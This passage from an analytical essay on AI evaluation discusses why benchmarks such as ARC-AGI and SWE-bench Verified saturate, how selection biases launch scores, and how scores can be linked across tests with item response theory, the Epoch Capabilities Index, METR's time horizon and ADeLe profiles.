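The index can also be high when scores have stagnated rather than saturated, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the ARC Prize Foundation listed four leading models with scores between 0.1% and 0.5% on 55 games. The formula gives those scores an index of 0.98, which puts a test that no model could do in the same band as one that every model has mastered. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, so readers should check the scores too.

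### What makes a benchmark last

Of the properties Akhtar and colleagues examined, a benchmark's age and number of tasks were most consistently linked to saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error and therefore a larger R for the same gap. The researchers' advice to use more tasks is still sound, as the 440-task calculation shows.

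Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no difference. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable, but they were newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49 for English-only ones. Hiding the test data had no measurable effect, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

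ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated, although Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as an example of an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure. Ten entries on ARC Prize's results list share a score of 98.5%, which gives a saturation index of exactly 1 however one counts the tasks.

Saturation can be good news. A test of whether models can add three-digit numbers has served its purpose once they all can. Saturation becomes a problem when people still want to use the scores to compare models, or when models get top scores without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

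### How long each version of ARC-AGI lasted

ARC Prize's contests set 85% as the mark for the grand prize, a convenient milestone for comparing the benchmark's versions. The table shows when a system passed 85% on each version's hidden tasks.

| Version | Released | Score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3, 87.5%, 20 December 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 89.2%, listed under 9 June 2026 | About 14½ months |
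| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 25 March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, 3 September 2026 | 5 months 9 days |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 25 March 2026 | None by early December 2026 | More than 8 months |

The ARC-AGI-2 date is approximate because the results list doesn't show when ARC Prize ran the test and another system may have passed 85% earlier. The test conditions also differ, since o3 passed 85% only at its high-compute setting.

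A benchmark can also be uninformative for years before it saturates. From 2020 to 2024, ARC-AGI-1 could hardly rank OpenAI's base models, which all scored 5% or less, although it separated the contest entries. ARC-AGI-2 scores spent longer in the range that separates leading systems. Those systems started below 10%. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task and 54% for a system that Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per task. On ARC-AGI-3, leading models passed through that range in about eight weeks, partly because the harness changed.

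Three versions are too few to predict how long the next will last. Better models are only one reason that the time has shortened, and stronger incentives are another. According to the foundation, the prize pool was $20,000 in the 2020 contest and $2 million in 2026. ARC-AGI-1 was obscure for most of its life, but by the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all reporting ARC-AGI results when they released models, so every major laboratory had a reason to do well on ARC-AGI-3 from the day it appeared.

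### Correcting and refreshing questions

The least disruptive change is to fix or remove faulty items. OpenAI did this when it paid developers to screen out faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and it released the result in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The set has 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. A model writes a patch for each task, and automated tests check whether it works.

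OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in 2026. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary of its reasons, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required details that the task never specified, such as the name of a function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI also thought that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had seen of the benchmark's software projects in training.

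The two faults make each other worse. If the tests reject every reasonable patch on 6% of the tasks, a model that relies only on the task description can't score above 94%. A model that scores 97% must have matched details it couldn't work out from the description, most likely because it had seen the original patches. Near the top of the scale, a higher score would then suggest memorization rather than better programming.

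Correcting the tests would stop them from unfairly rejecting answers, but models would still be familiar with the tasks. A correction keeps the task, the format and most of the items. Old scores remain usable if the maintainers have saved the old answers and can mark them again. But maintainers tend to look for faults among the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did. They then find tests that are too strict but miss tests that accept broken patches, so these corrections can only raise scores.

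Replacing questions on a schedule is a better way to avoid testing models on questions they have already seen. LiveBench, launched in 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent material such as mathematics competitions and research papers. A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training ended. The subjects, format and scoring stay much the same.

Refreshing a benchmark makes it harder to compare scores over time. If the maintainers replace a sixth of the questions every month, a model tested in January and another tested in July would answer entirely different questions, and the second might score higher because its questions happened to be easier. The maintainers can retest the January model in July, but only while its developer still offers it. Refreshing also doesn't fix saturation if the new questions are as easy as the old ones, and developers can still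 train on thousands of questions in the same style.

### Harder tasks in the same format

When new questions of the same kind are no longer hard enough, maintainers can keep the benchmark's format and raise the difficulty. SuperGLUE did this in 2019, a year after GLUE was released. It kept the two GLUE tasks that were hardest for models and added more difficult ones. Models passed its human baseline in less than two years.

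ARC-AGI-2 is a more radical example. ARC Prize (2025) increased each evaluation set from 100 tasks to 120, removed every task that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved, tested the new sets on people, and designed tasks around the weaknesses it had seen in reasoning models. For example, those models could usually find one global rule, but struggled when several rules interacted or when the context determined which rule applied.

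| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average human tester | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3, lower-compute setting | 75.7% | About 4% (estimated) |
| ARChitects | 53.5% | 3% |
| o3-mini-high | 35% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

The human average in this table barely changed between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it would probably have fallen if the new tasks were simply harder for everyone. ARC Prize concluded that the new tasks were about as easy for people as the old ones. That is true of accuracy but not of effort, since by the foundation's later figures people take ten times as long on an ARC-AGI-2 task. The two human averages also come from different kinds of task set, as the testers for ARC-AGI-1 worked on public tasks.

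Keeping the format let teams reuse their software and meant readers could still interpret a score as the share of puzzles solved. It also let developers reuse what they had learned about coloured grids, including how to generate lookalike puzzles for training, so they started on the harder version with an advantage they hadn't had in 2019.

### Changing the format

ARC-AGI-3 removed that head start by replacing puzzles with games. The foundation lists four abilities the games require: exploring to gather information, modelling how the game works, setting a goal without being given one, and planning and carrying out the steps to reach it. Of these, the earlier versions required only modelling.

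A model's score could fall from about 69% on ARC-AGI-2 to under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 without the model having lost any ability or the earlier score being false. ARC-AGI-3 requires three things that ARC-AGI-2 did not, and a model that lacks any one of them can fail a game. It also depends much more on memory, which is why the harness came to matter so much. The series has kept its name, its list of Core Knowledge and its rule that people must be able to do every task, but its scores no longer measure the same ability.

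A new format also takes a lot of work to build. The foundation set up its own game studio, tried a commercial game engine, found it too slow and wrote another. Its staff tested 414 candidate games on people, and the finished benchmark has 135. If the foundation had only wanted new grid puzzles, it could have reused nearly all of its existing tools.

Some faults appear only after a new format is in use. Within six months of launching its new format, ARC Prize had changed the human baseline, raised the cap on level scores and added a second harness. ARC-AGI-1 also had flaws, but there was much less to adjust because its answers were scored as right or wrong.

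### Retiring a benchmark

Maintainers can also stop using a benchmark for its main purpose. ARC Prize's 2025 contest dropped ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation announced in spring 2026 that the ARC-AGI-2 contest would end that year. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) promised to pay the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the best open-source entry whether or not anyone reached 85%.

The best contest score was still 24% at that point, so ARC Prize set the end date by the calendar, not because the contest was saturated. The timing turned out well, because four teams passed 85% and the guarantee wasn't needed. EconoTimes describes Yi-Chia Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

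Maintainers who replace a benchmark on a regular schedule, rather than waiting for it to saturate, are harder to accuse of keeping it for as long as it suits them. ARC Prize commits in its testing policy to releasing a new version roughly every year, and ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out a year and a day apart.

Releasing a new version every year is too slow if a version lasts five months. Leading models with the Provider Adapter have scored near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 since September 2026, and ARC-AGI-4 isn't due until early 2027. Until then, ARC-AGI-3 can still separate those models with the Standard harness, which critics consider unfair, because their scores range from about 50% to 81%.

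Retired benchmarks also keep some uses, because a test that is saturated for the best models can still be informative about others. Small networks trained only on puzzles score around 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, so a researcher who wants to know whether a tiny model can learn from three examples can keep using these older puzzles. But researchers should stop citing scores on them as evidence of progress at the frontier.

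### Why launch scores are low

Makers of new benchmarks often report that the best AI systems score close to zero. How much a low score means depends on how they chose the tasks.

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks for a benchmark. The benchmark's makers run it once, discard the 600 or so tasks it solved, and publish the 400 or so it failed, on which its score is 0%. If someone runs the same system again, it still has a 60% chance on each task, so it solves about 240 of them and its score rises to about 60%.

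In practice, some failures are bad luck and others aren't. Imagine instead that the system always solves 500 of the tasks, never solves 300, and has an even chance on the remaining 200. It still solves 600 on average, and the makers still keep about 400. But only 100 of those are tasks that it could have solved, so a second run gets about 50 right, or 12.5%. In general, if *p* is the system's chance on a task, the expected score on the second run is

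average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ average of (1 − *p*)

where both averages cover all the candidate tasks. Makers can measure this effect by running the same system again on the finished benchmark before they publish. The second score is the fair starting point for judging later progress.

Filtering also biases comparisons against the models used to filter. In the first example, an equally able system that failed on different tasks would score 60% on the published set, far above the system used for filtering. This is another failure of measurement invariance, because systems with the same ability get different scores.

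Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. Because of this filter, low scores were to be expected, and the best models scored under 10% at launch. The result shows that experts can write questions that these models fail, but not what share of expert questions they fail.

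ARC Prize's main filter keeps a task if at least two people solve it, whether or not AI systems can. A low score is therefore more informative than one on a benchmark that discards tasks just because AI systems solve them.

ARC-AGI-2 doesn't follow the rule strictly, however. Its makers removed every task that had been solved in the 2020 contest, so they selected partly for tasks that machines had failed, though this mostly affects brute-force search. ARC Prize also based its estimate of o3's score on ARC-AGI-2, about 4%, on tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1, where o3 had scored 75.7%. If 4% is roughly the share of those tasks that o3 had solved, most of the tasks carried over were ones it had failed. The makers may have got this result by keeping the hardest tasks, without looking at o3's answers. Either way, the choice of tasks accounts for some of the drop from 75.7% to 4%.

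For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation checked that random play almost never beat any level after the first. This filter can explain little of the low scores at launch, because random play is much weaker than a leading model. But the designers also used early AI results to guide their choices, and they dropped the style of game that brute force could win.

The choice of format also introduces selection, which no filter on individual tasks can remove. ARC Prize looks for formats in which people do well and AI does badly, then builds a benchmark in one of them. A launch score of 0.5% shows that the designers found a real weakness, but not whether such weaknesses are widespread or took a long search to find.

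### The argument about moving goalposts

Chollet and the foundation say that ARC-AGI measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. On this view, replacing a test that AI has passed shifts the measurement to what AI still can't do, without changing what counts as human-level general intelligence.

The obvious objection is that no result can prove ARC Prize wrong, because it treats failure on a new version as evidence of a gap and responds to success by making another version. The release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates this. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "Welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, noting that it had warned at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't be proof of AGI.

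ARC Prize had already answered the objection in 2025, when it wrote that AGI will have arrived once the gap is zero and its designers can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. So a search that finds no such tasks would prove the claim "this is not yet AGI" wrong.

This reply is good, but it works better for showing that a gap exists than for showing that there is none. ARC Prize can show a gap with just one kind of task that ordinary people can do and the best AI can't, and anyone can check it. It produced such a task in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, at least for the harness it used. Showing that there is no gap requires someone to search for such a task and fail to find one. ARC Prize hasn't said who should search, for how long, or which tasks would count, so designers who find nothing can always keep looking.

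The wording of the definition has also changed. In 2025, the gap consisted of tasks that are easy for humans. In 2026, the foundation defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The second standard is much higher because it includes skills that take people years to learn, so a system could meet the first and still be far from meeting the second.

The goalposts have also moved in AI's favour. In its April 2026 paper, ARC Prize said that beating ARC-AGI-3 meant matching human efficiency across the private games, and that official scores would not use a harness. In September, it wrote that Astra "clears this bar", although Astra did so only with the Provider Adapter and not with the Standard harness, which is closer to the April conditions. ARC Prize had sensible reasons for adding the Provider Adapter condition, but an organisation that only wanted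 to keep AGI out of reach would not have added it.

In July, before Astra's release, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were "just a fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory, and what that would mean for ARC-AGI-4. The lack of better memory features did turn out to explain a large part of the low scores. That counts against the strongest claims people made for ARC-AGI-3 at launch, but not against looking for another gap.

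### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

ARC Prize aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas, not only apply known ones. This fits ARC Prize's statement in September that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Bauschard also listed open-ended invention among the things Astra had not yet shown.

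Because of its timing, the plan will look to some people like moving the goalposts. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team counts this among the year's evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems *once they are formalised*. On that account, the remaining step is the earlier one of coming up with the problem or concept.

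That distinction is reasonable, but it will be hard to turn into a benchmark. Grid puzzles have answer keys and games have winning states, but inventions have neither, since a list of acceptable inventions would already contain the ideas the system is supposed to create. Designers could judge an idea by its results, for example by whether it lets a simulated machine do something no known design can. This would reward useful ideas over strange ones, but a system could also succeed by trying millions of designs, which is the brute force that ARC Prize has spent years trying to exclude.

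The human comparison may be harder still. Every version of ARC-AGI so far has relied on tasks that members of the public can do in minutes, but few people produce an important new idea on demand in a 90-minute session. If ARC-AGI-4 requires major inventions, most people will fail as well, and the test won't measure the gap that ARC Prize defined in 2025. If it requires only small inventions, such as a new use for an unfamiliar tool, the human comparison will still work, but passing will be only weak evidence that a system can make the kind of invention that changes a science.

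### Commitments that would make the claim testable

ARC Prize could answer most of its critics by settling a few things before the next results come in, starting with which tasks count. For instance, a task might qualify if at least half of a representative sample of adults can do it within 30 minutes without special training. The current rule of two successes out of about ten allows tasks that most people fail, and a gap on those tasks doesn't show that AI falls short of ordinary human ability.

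It could then report how hard the gap was to find. Suppose designers propose 50 kinds of task that meet the human standard, and the best AI does badly on 40 of them. Two years later they propose another 50, and the best AI at that time does badly on five. AI might still score near zero on each year's benchmark at launch, because each was built from tasks that AI failed. The fall from 40 to five would show progress that is not visible in the launch scores. ARC Prize already keeps records of its rejected games, so publishing a figure like this would take little extra work.

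ARC Prize's 2025 definition needs a stopping rule. If AI still failed at 5% of the task types that people find easy, there would be about a 95% chance that a random sample of 60 easy types included at least one of those failures. Finding none in such a sample would therefore be good evidence that the remaining gap was below 5%. Skilled designers don't choose at random but look where they expect AI to be weak. If they found none, that would be even more convincing, provided that several independent teams took part and had enough time and money. After such a search, ARC Prize would have to say that the gap it defined in 2025 had closed.

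The harness and spending limit also need to be fixed in advance, since changing either after the results are in can turn a failure into a pass. The rule for retirement needs to be fixed in advance too, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers write such rules when they design a benchmark. For example, a version could be replaced when the top five models from different companies score above 90% and are within the margin of error of each other. The 90% threshold would avoid retiring a test because all the models have similarly low scores.

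ARC Prize could publish, alongside ARC-AGI-4, the scores it expects the best models to reach after six months and after a year, and state which result would change its view of current AI. It has reported a failed prediction before, when Astra needed no more actions than people did.

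## Comparing scores across different versions and tests

When a harder version of a benchmark comes out, as ARC-AGI-3 did after ARC-AGI-2, a system's score can fall from 90% to 10% without the system losing any ability. To compare the two scores, researchers have to work out how much harder the new test is. Placing scores from different tests on one scale is called linking, and school examiners have done it for decades because each year's pupils sit a different paper.

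### How linking works

Two tests can be linked only if they have something in common. The test developers might keep 20 old tasks in the new version, so that a new system's result on those tasks shows where it stands on the old scale. Or they might run the same systems on both versions and measure how much their scores differ.

Percentages are a poor measure of how far apart two systems are, because they run out at 0% and 100%. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, replaces them with a curve:

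P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the system's ability and *D* is the test's difficulty, measured in the same units. When they are equal, the system scores 50%. The slope, *a*, sets how quickly the score rises as ability passes difficulty.

Suppose *a* is 1 for both tests. System A scored 90% on the old test, so its ability is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20 units, above that test's difficulty. It scored 10% on the new test, so its ability is 2.20 units below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 4.39 units harder than the old one (the sum before rounding). System B took only the new test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. This puts B's ability 2.20 units above A's, and B should score about 98.8% on the old test.

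That prediction depends on the slope. If the new test had a slope of 2, A's score of 10% would put it only 1.10 units below the new test's difficulty, and B's expected score on the old test would be 96.4%. Scores from one shared system aren't enough to estimate both the slope and the difficulty, so linking the tests requires several systems of different abilities.

Suppose a system of another kind scores 50% on the new test but 80% on the old one. Its score on the new test places it level with B, but its score on the old test places it three units lower. No single value of *C* fits both results, so how much harder the new test is depends on the kind of system taking it. The old test may reward familiarity with a format that A and B have practised and this system hasn't.

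ARC-AGI has this problem. Here is the gap in difficulty between the first two versions, worked out separately from each solver's scores with a slope of 1:

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Implied gap in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, lower-compute setting | 75.7% | About 4% (estimated) | 4.3 |
| ARChitects | 53.5% | 3% | 3.6 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | About 45% | About 8% | 2.2 |
| Average human tester | 64.2% | 60% | 0.2 |

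Choosing other slopes wouldn't help, because on a common scale whoever does better on one test should also do better on the other. The average tester scored 11 points below o3 on the first version but about 56 points above it on the second. The scores come from different sets of tasks, and 3% of 120 puzzles is only three or four puzzles, so the differences among the machines may be partly noise, but noise can't explain the human result. The two versions lack measurement invariance between people and these AI systems, so a link based on machines' scores would be wrong for people.

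Shared questions can also distort the comparison if they leak. Suppose a new group of systems would score 60% on the old tasks without a leak, and scores 50% on the new ones. The new tasks are then 0.4 units harder. If a leak lifts the score on the old tasks to 90%, the new tasks will look 2.2 units harder, and the systems will seem more able than they are. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that test makers in education routinely watch for shifts in how people do on reused questions, partly to catch leaks. Doing the same for AI requires results on each question, but most benchmarks publish only a total.

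Saturated tests are poor links between sets of scores, even when none of their questions have leaked, because one more correct answer near the maximum score changes the estimate of a system's ability too much. On a test of 120 tasks with a slope of 1, going from 60 correct answers to 61 raises the estimate by 0.03 units, while going from 118 to 119 raises it by 0.70.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

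The same curve can link dozens of tests at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The study left out models with fewer than four scores so that the benchmarks would have enough models in common. A program then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

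Many sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. The predictions stay the same if 5 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one old language test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, although the estimates did not use release dates.

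Epoch AI, the research group where three of the five authors worked, publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3, and counts 264 models. The benchmark scores come from Epoch's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports.

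Epoch adjusts the scores before fitting the curve. It rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing earns zero, and it corrects for known errors. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers were faulty, so Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score, and a raw 40% becomes about 70%. The corrected second version enters the index as a separate benchmark. If a model has taken both versions, only the newer score counts, so the two versions are linked only through other benchmarks that the models share.

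For each benchmark, Epoch uses a model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort. A model's index can therefore combine results from several settings and reflect better overall performance than any one of them achieved.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. By then Epoch had switched to a Bayesian calculation, which gives each model a range of plausible abilities. This allows direct comparisons, such as a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The switch changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

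The slopes help to explain why some benchmarks wear out so fast. Epoch compares ARC-AGI (presumably the first version, since models at this level scored near zero on the second) with WeirdML, a benchmark of the same estimated difficulty:

| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 25% | 39% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 72% | 59% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 13 | About 35 |

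Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, their scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A benchmark whose scores rise quickly with capability, as ARC-AGI's do, separates similar models well, but only for a short time.

#### When the index's benchmarks saturate

Epoch can keep a saturated benchmark in the index because the benchmark still separates older models. But the curve never reaches 100%, and the new calculation can't accept a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch lowers perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how much the ability estimates depend on this choice. If ARC-AGI were a model's only result, a score of 99.9% would imply an ability 11 points higher than a score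 of 99%. A model's other results reduce this effect, but they reduce it less when the model has mastered more benchmarks.

Epoch also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. This rule could exclude a very strong model because there aren't yet enough tests on which it would score below 90%.

When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, we can tell that the test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Later results correct this, but Epoch AI warns that they can also shift a model's score slightly even if nobody has retested it, because each update recalculates all the estimates together.

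How well two sets of scores can be linked depends on how much they overlap. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic runs an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. So few scores connect it to Epoch's public data that the two sets of index values aren't directly comparable, even though they share a method and a name.

### METR's time horizon

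METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They collected tasks, mostly in software, then timed skilled people doing some of them and estimated times for the rest. AI systems then attempted the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

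The calculation uses the same kind of curve as before:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the system's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the earlier formula with ability equal to ln *h* and difficulty equal to ln *t*. The time a person takes sets each task's difficulty in advance, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from how well AI systems do.

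A system with a four-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. Its 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes, so a "four-hour horizon" doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand over four hours of work.

According to Ho and colleagues, METR's original study found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and possibly every four months from 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

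One reason is that when a system completes nearly all of the longest tasks, one more success can more than double its estimated horizon. Suppose the 20 longest tasks in a set each take people 16 hours, and *β* is 1. The formula gives an estimated horizon of 144 hours for a system that completes 18 of them and 304 hours for one that completes 19. Both estimates describe tasks far longer than any in the set.

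Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. To time one person on each of 100 tasks that take 80 hours, METR would have to pay for 8,000 hours of skilled work, about four years of one person's time. AI systems would probably have improved by the time it finished.

METR's scale is more stable than Epoch's, because the time a person needs for a task doesn't change when a company releases a new model. But two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. A program can easily copy figures between 300 forms, while finding out what a client really wants may be hard for any current system. If METR changed the mix of tasks, the same model's time horizon could change.

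#### Converting one scale into the other

Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predicted METR's horizons well. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest, where the scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, predicted horizons less well than guessing the average, although METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks.

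This is decent evidence that pooling many benchmarks gives a better forecast than using one. It is weaker evidence that the two scales measure the same ability, since newer models tend to do better on both. The METR horizons are also among the 59 inputs to today's ECI, so agreement between the two is no longer independent confirmation.

When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was that five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which would mean 4.8 doublings, or a horizon about 28 times as long. The formula from Ho and colleagues puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, so Fable 5.2's would be about 84 hours, or two working weeks. I wouldn't put much weight on that figure, because it extrapolates a relationship from 2025 well beyond the models it was based on, and direct measurements are least reliable in this range.

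### ADeLe's profiles of tasks and models

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", replaces a single score with a profile. The ADeLe Team wrote rubrics for 18 demands a task can make, including attention, logical reasoning, knowledge of particular sciences, and volume, which reflects how long the task would take a person. Evaluators use the rubrics to rate the level of each demand in a task.

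They then plot a model's success rate against the level of each demand. If a model solves nearly all tasks at reasoning level 2, half at level 3 and few at level 4, its reasoning is at about level 3. Repeating this for every demand gives 18 curves. A statistical model combines these curves with a new task's demand ratings to predict whether the AI model will solve it. The model in this example will probably fail a task that needs level 4 reasoning but hardly any specialist knowledge, because its reasoning is too weak.

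The team tested its forecasts on 15 language models. On kinds of task not used to fit them, the forecasts scored between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The forecasts for GPT-4o scored highest. Given one task GPT-4o solved and one it failed, they rated the solved task as the more likely success about 85% of the time. On familiar kinds of task the figure was 88%, so the forecasts were only slightly less accurate on new ones.

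The same ratings can show which abilities a benchmark requires. The team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the questions required. The highest overlap was 40%, for SciBench, and nine benchmarks had none. These results depend on where the team draws the line between measuring an ability and merely needing some of it, but they are still a reason to be cautious about names such as "Reasoning".

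In principle, ADeLe handles a change of version better than the other two measures. A new test doesn't need to share any questions or systems with the old one, because evaluators can rate both sets of tasks with the same rubrics. Adding new models doesn't change the scale either. But if every model solved tasks at all the rated levels, ADeLe would reach a ceiling like any other test, and evaluators would have to find harder tasks and perhaps define higher levels. For some demands, the published data have only one task at a given level.

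The ADeLe paper was first released as a preprint early in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but its results only cover models from GPT-3's generation up to o1. The team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since, and wants other researchers to help build newer versions of ADeLe. So ADeLe has no profile for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra to compare with their ECI scores.

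### Averages with version numbers

Some organisations don't link tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, instead combines a fixed group of benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. It runs every model itself with the same harness, so the index has fewer gaps and inconsistencies than a collection of published scores. When the company changes the group of benchmarks, it gives the index a new version number.

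An invented example shows why the version number matters. A model scores 95%, 80%, 60% and 45% on four tests, for an average of 70%. The company replaces the first test, which is saturated, with a harder one on which the model scores 15%, and the average falls to 50%. A chart that combined the old and new averages would show a 20-point drop even though the model had not changed.

Rerunning older models on the new tests makes scores comparable across versions of an index, as it does for a refreshed benchmark, and avoids the assumptions behind Epoch's curve. But this works only for models that somebody can still run, and each new version can also change the ranking by changing what counts towards the score. The benchmarks within an index also have versions, so two indices can appear to share a benchmark when they use different versions of it. For example, the data Zhu took from Artificial Analysis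 in July 2026 used Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Epoch's list has Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The two approaches can give different results for the same models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. In November, Epoch gave Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Both results can be correct for their own index. Epoch's 99% takes the choice of benchmarks and the assumption of a single ability as given, so it doesn't account for the possibility that another equally reasonable set of tests would rank the models differently.

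### One dimension or several

ECI assumes that one number describes each model. Ho and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity, knowing it was not exactly true. To test how well it held, they compared each benchmark's actual scores with those the curve predicted. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average.

Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Epoch's Greg Burnham found a second dimension he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ in coding ability, which matters to a programmer choosing between them.

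Different researchers have found one, two, three and eight dimensions in the correlations between benchmarks. The ADeLe Team attributes this disagreement partly to the choice of models. If every model in a study can read well, reading explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis won't detect it, however much the tasks depend on it. The number of dimensions found can therefore change with each generation of models, even if the tasks stay the same.

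The team also argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are "jagged", meaning brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. I don't think this follows. Suppose all models are excellent at algebra and bad at reading maps, and any model that is better at one is also better at the other. A single number would rank them perfectly, though every model would be jagged by human standards. Models can differ from each other along a single dimension and still differ greatly from people, as the ARC-AGI scores above suggest.

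A fixed list of 18 demands makes a weaker assumption, but it can still leave something out. ADeLe's first version was built for language models that answer questions. It has no separate demand for remembering discoveries over hundreds of moves, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Forecasts for an agent that relies on that ability could fail, and none of the 18 curves would show why. The team intends ADeLe to be extended, and says the initial choice of demands matters less than testing whether they predict results. That is the right test, but it has to be repeated for each new kind of system.

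### Reading a single trend line

The main benefit of linking is a longer record. No single benchmark in Epoch's collection could distinguish both GPT-4 from its contemporaries in 2023 and Fable 5.2 from Astra in 2026. A linked scale can cover both periods, and a fluke on one test affects it less.

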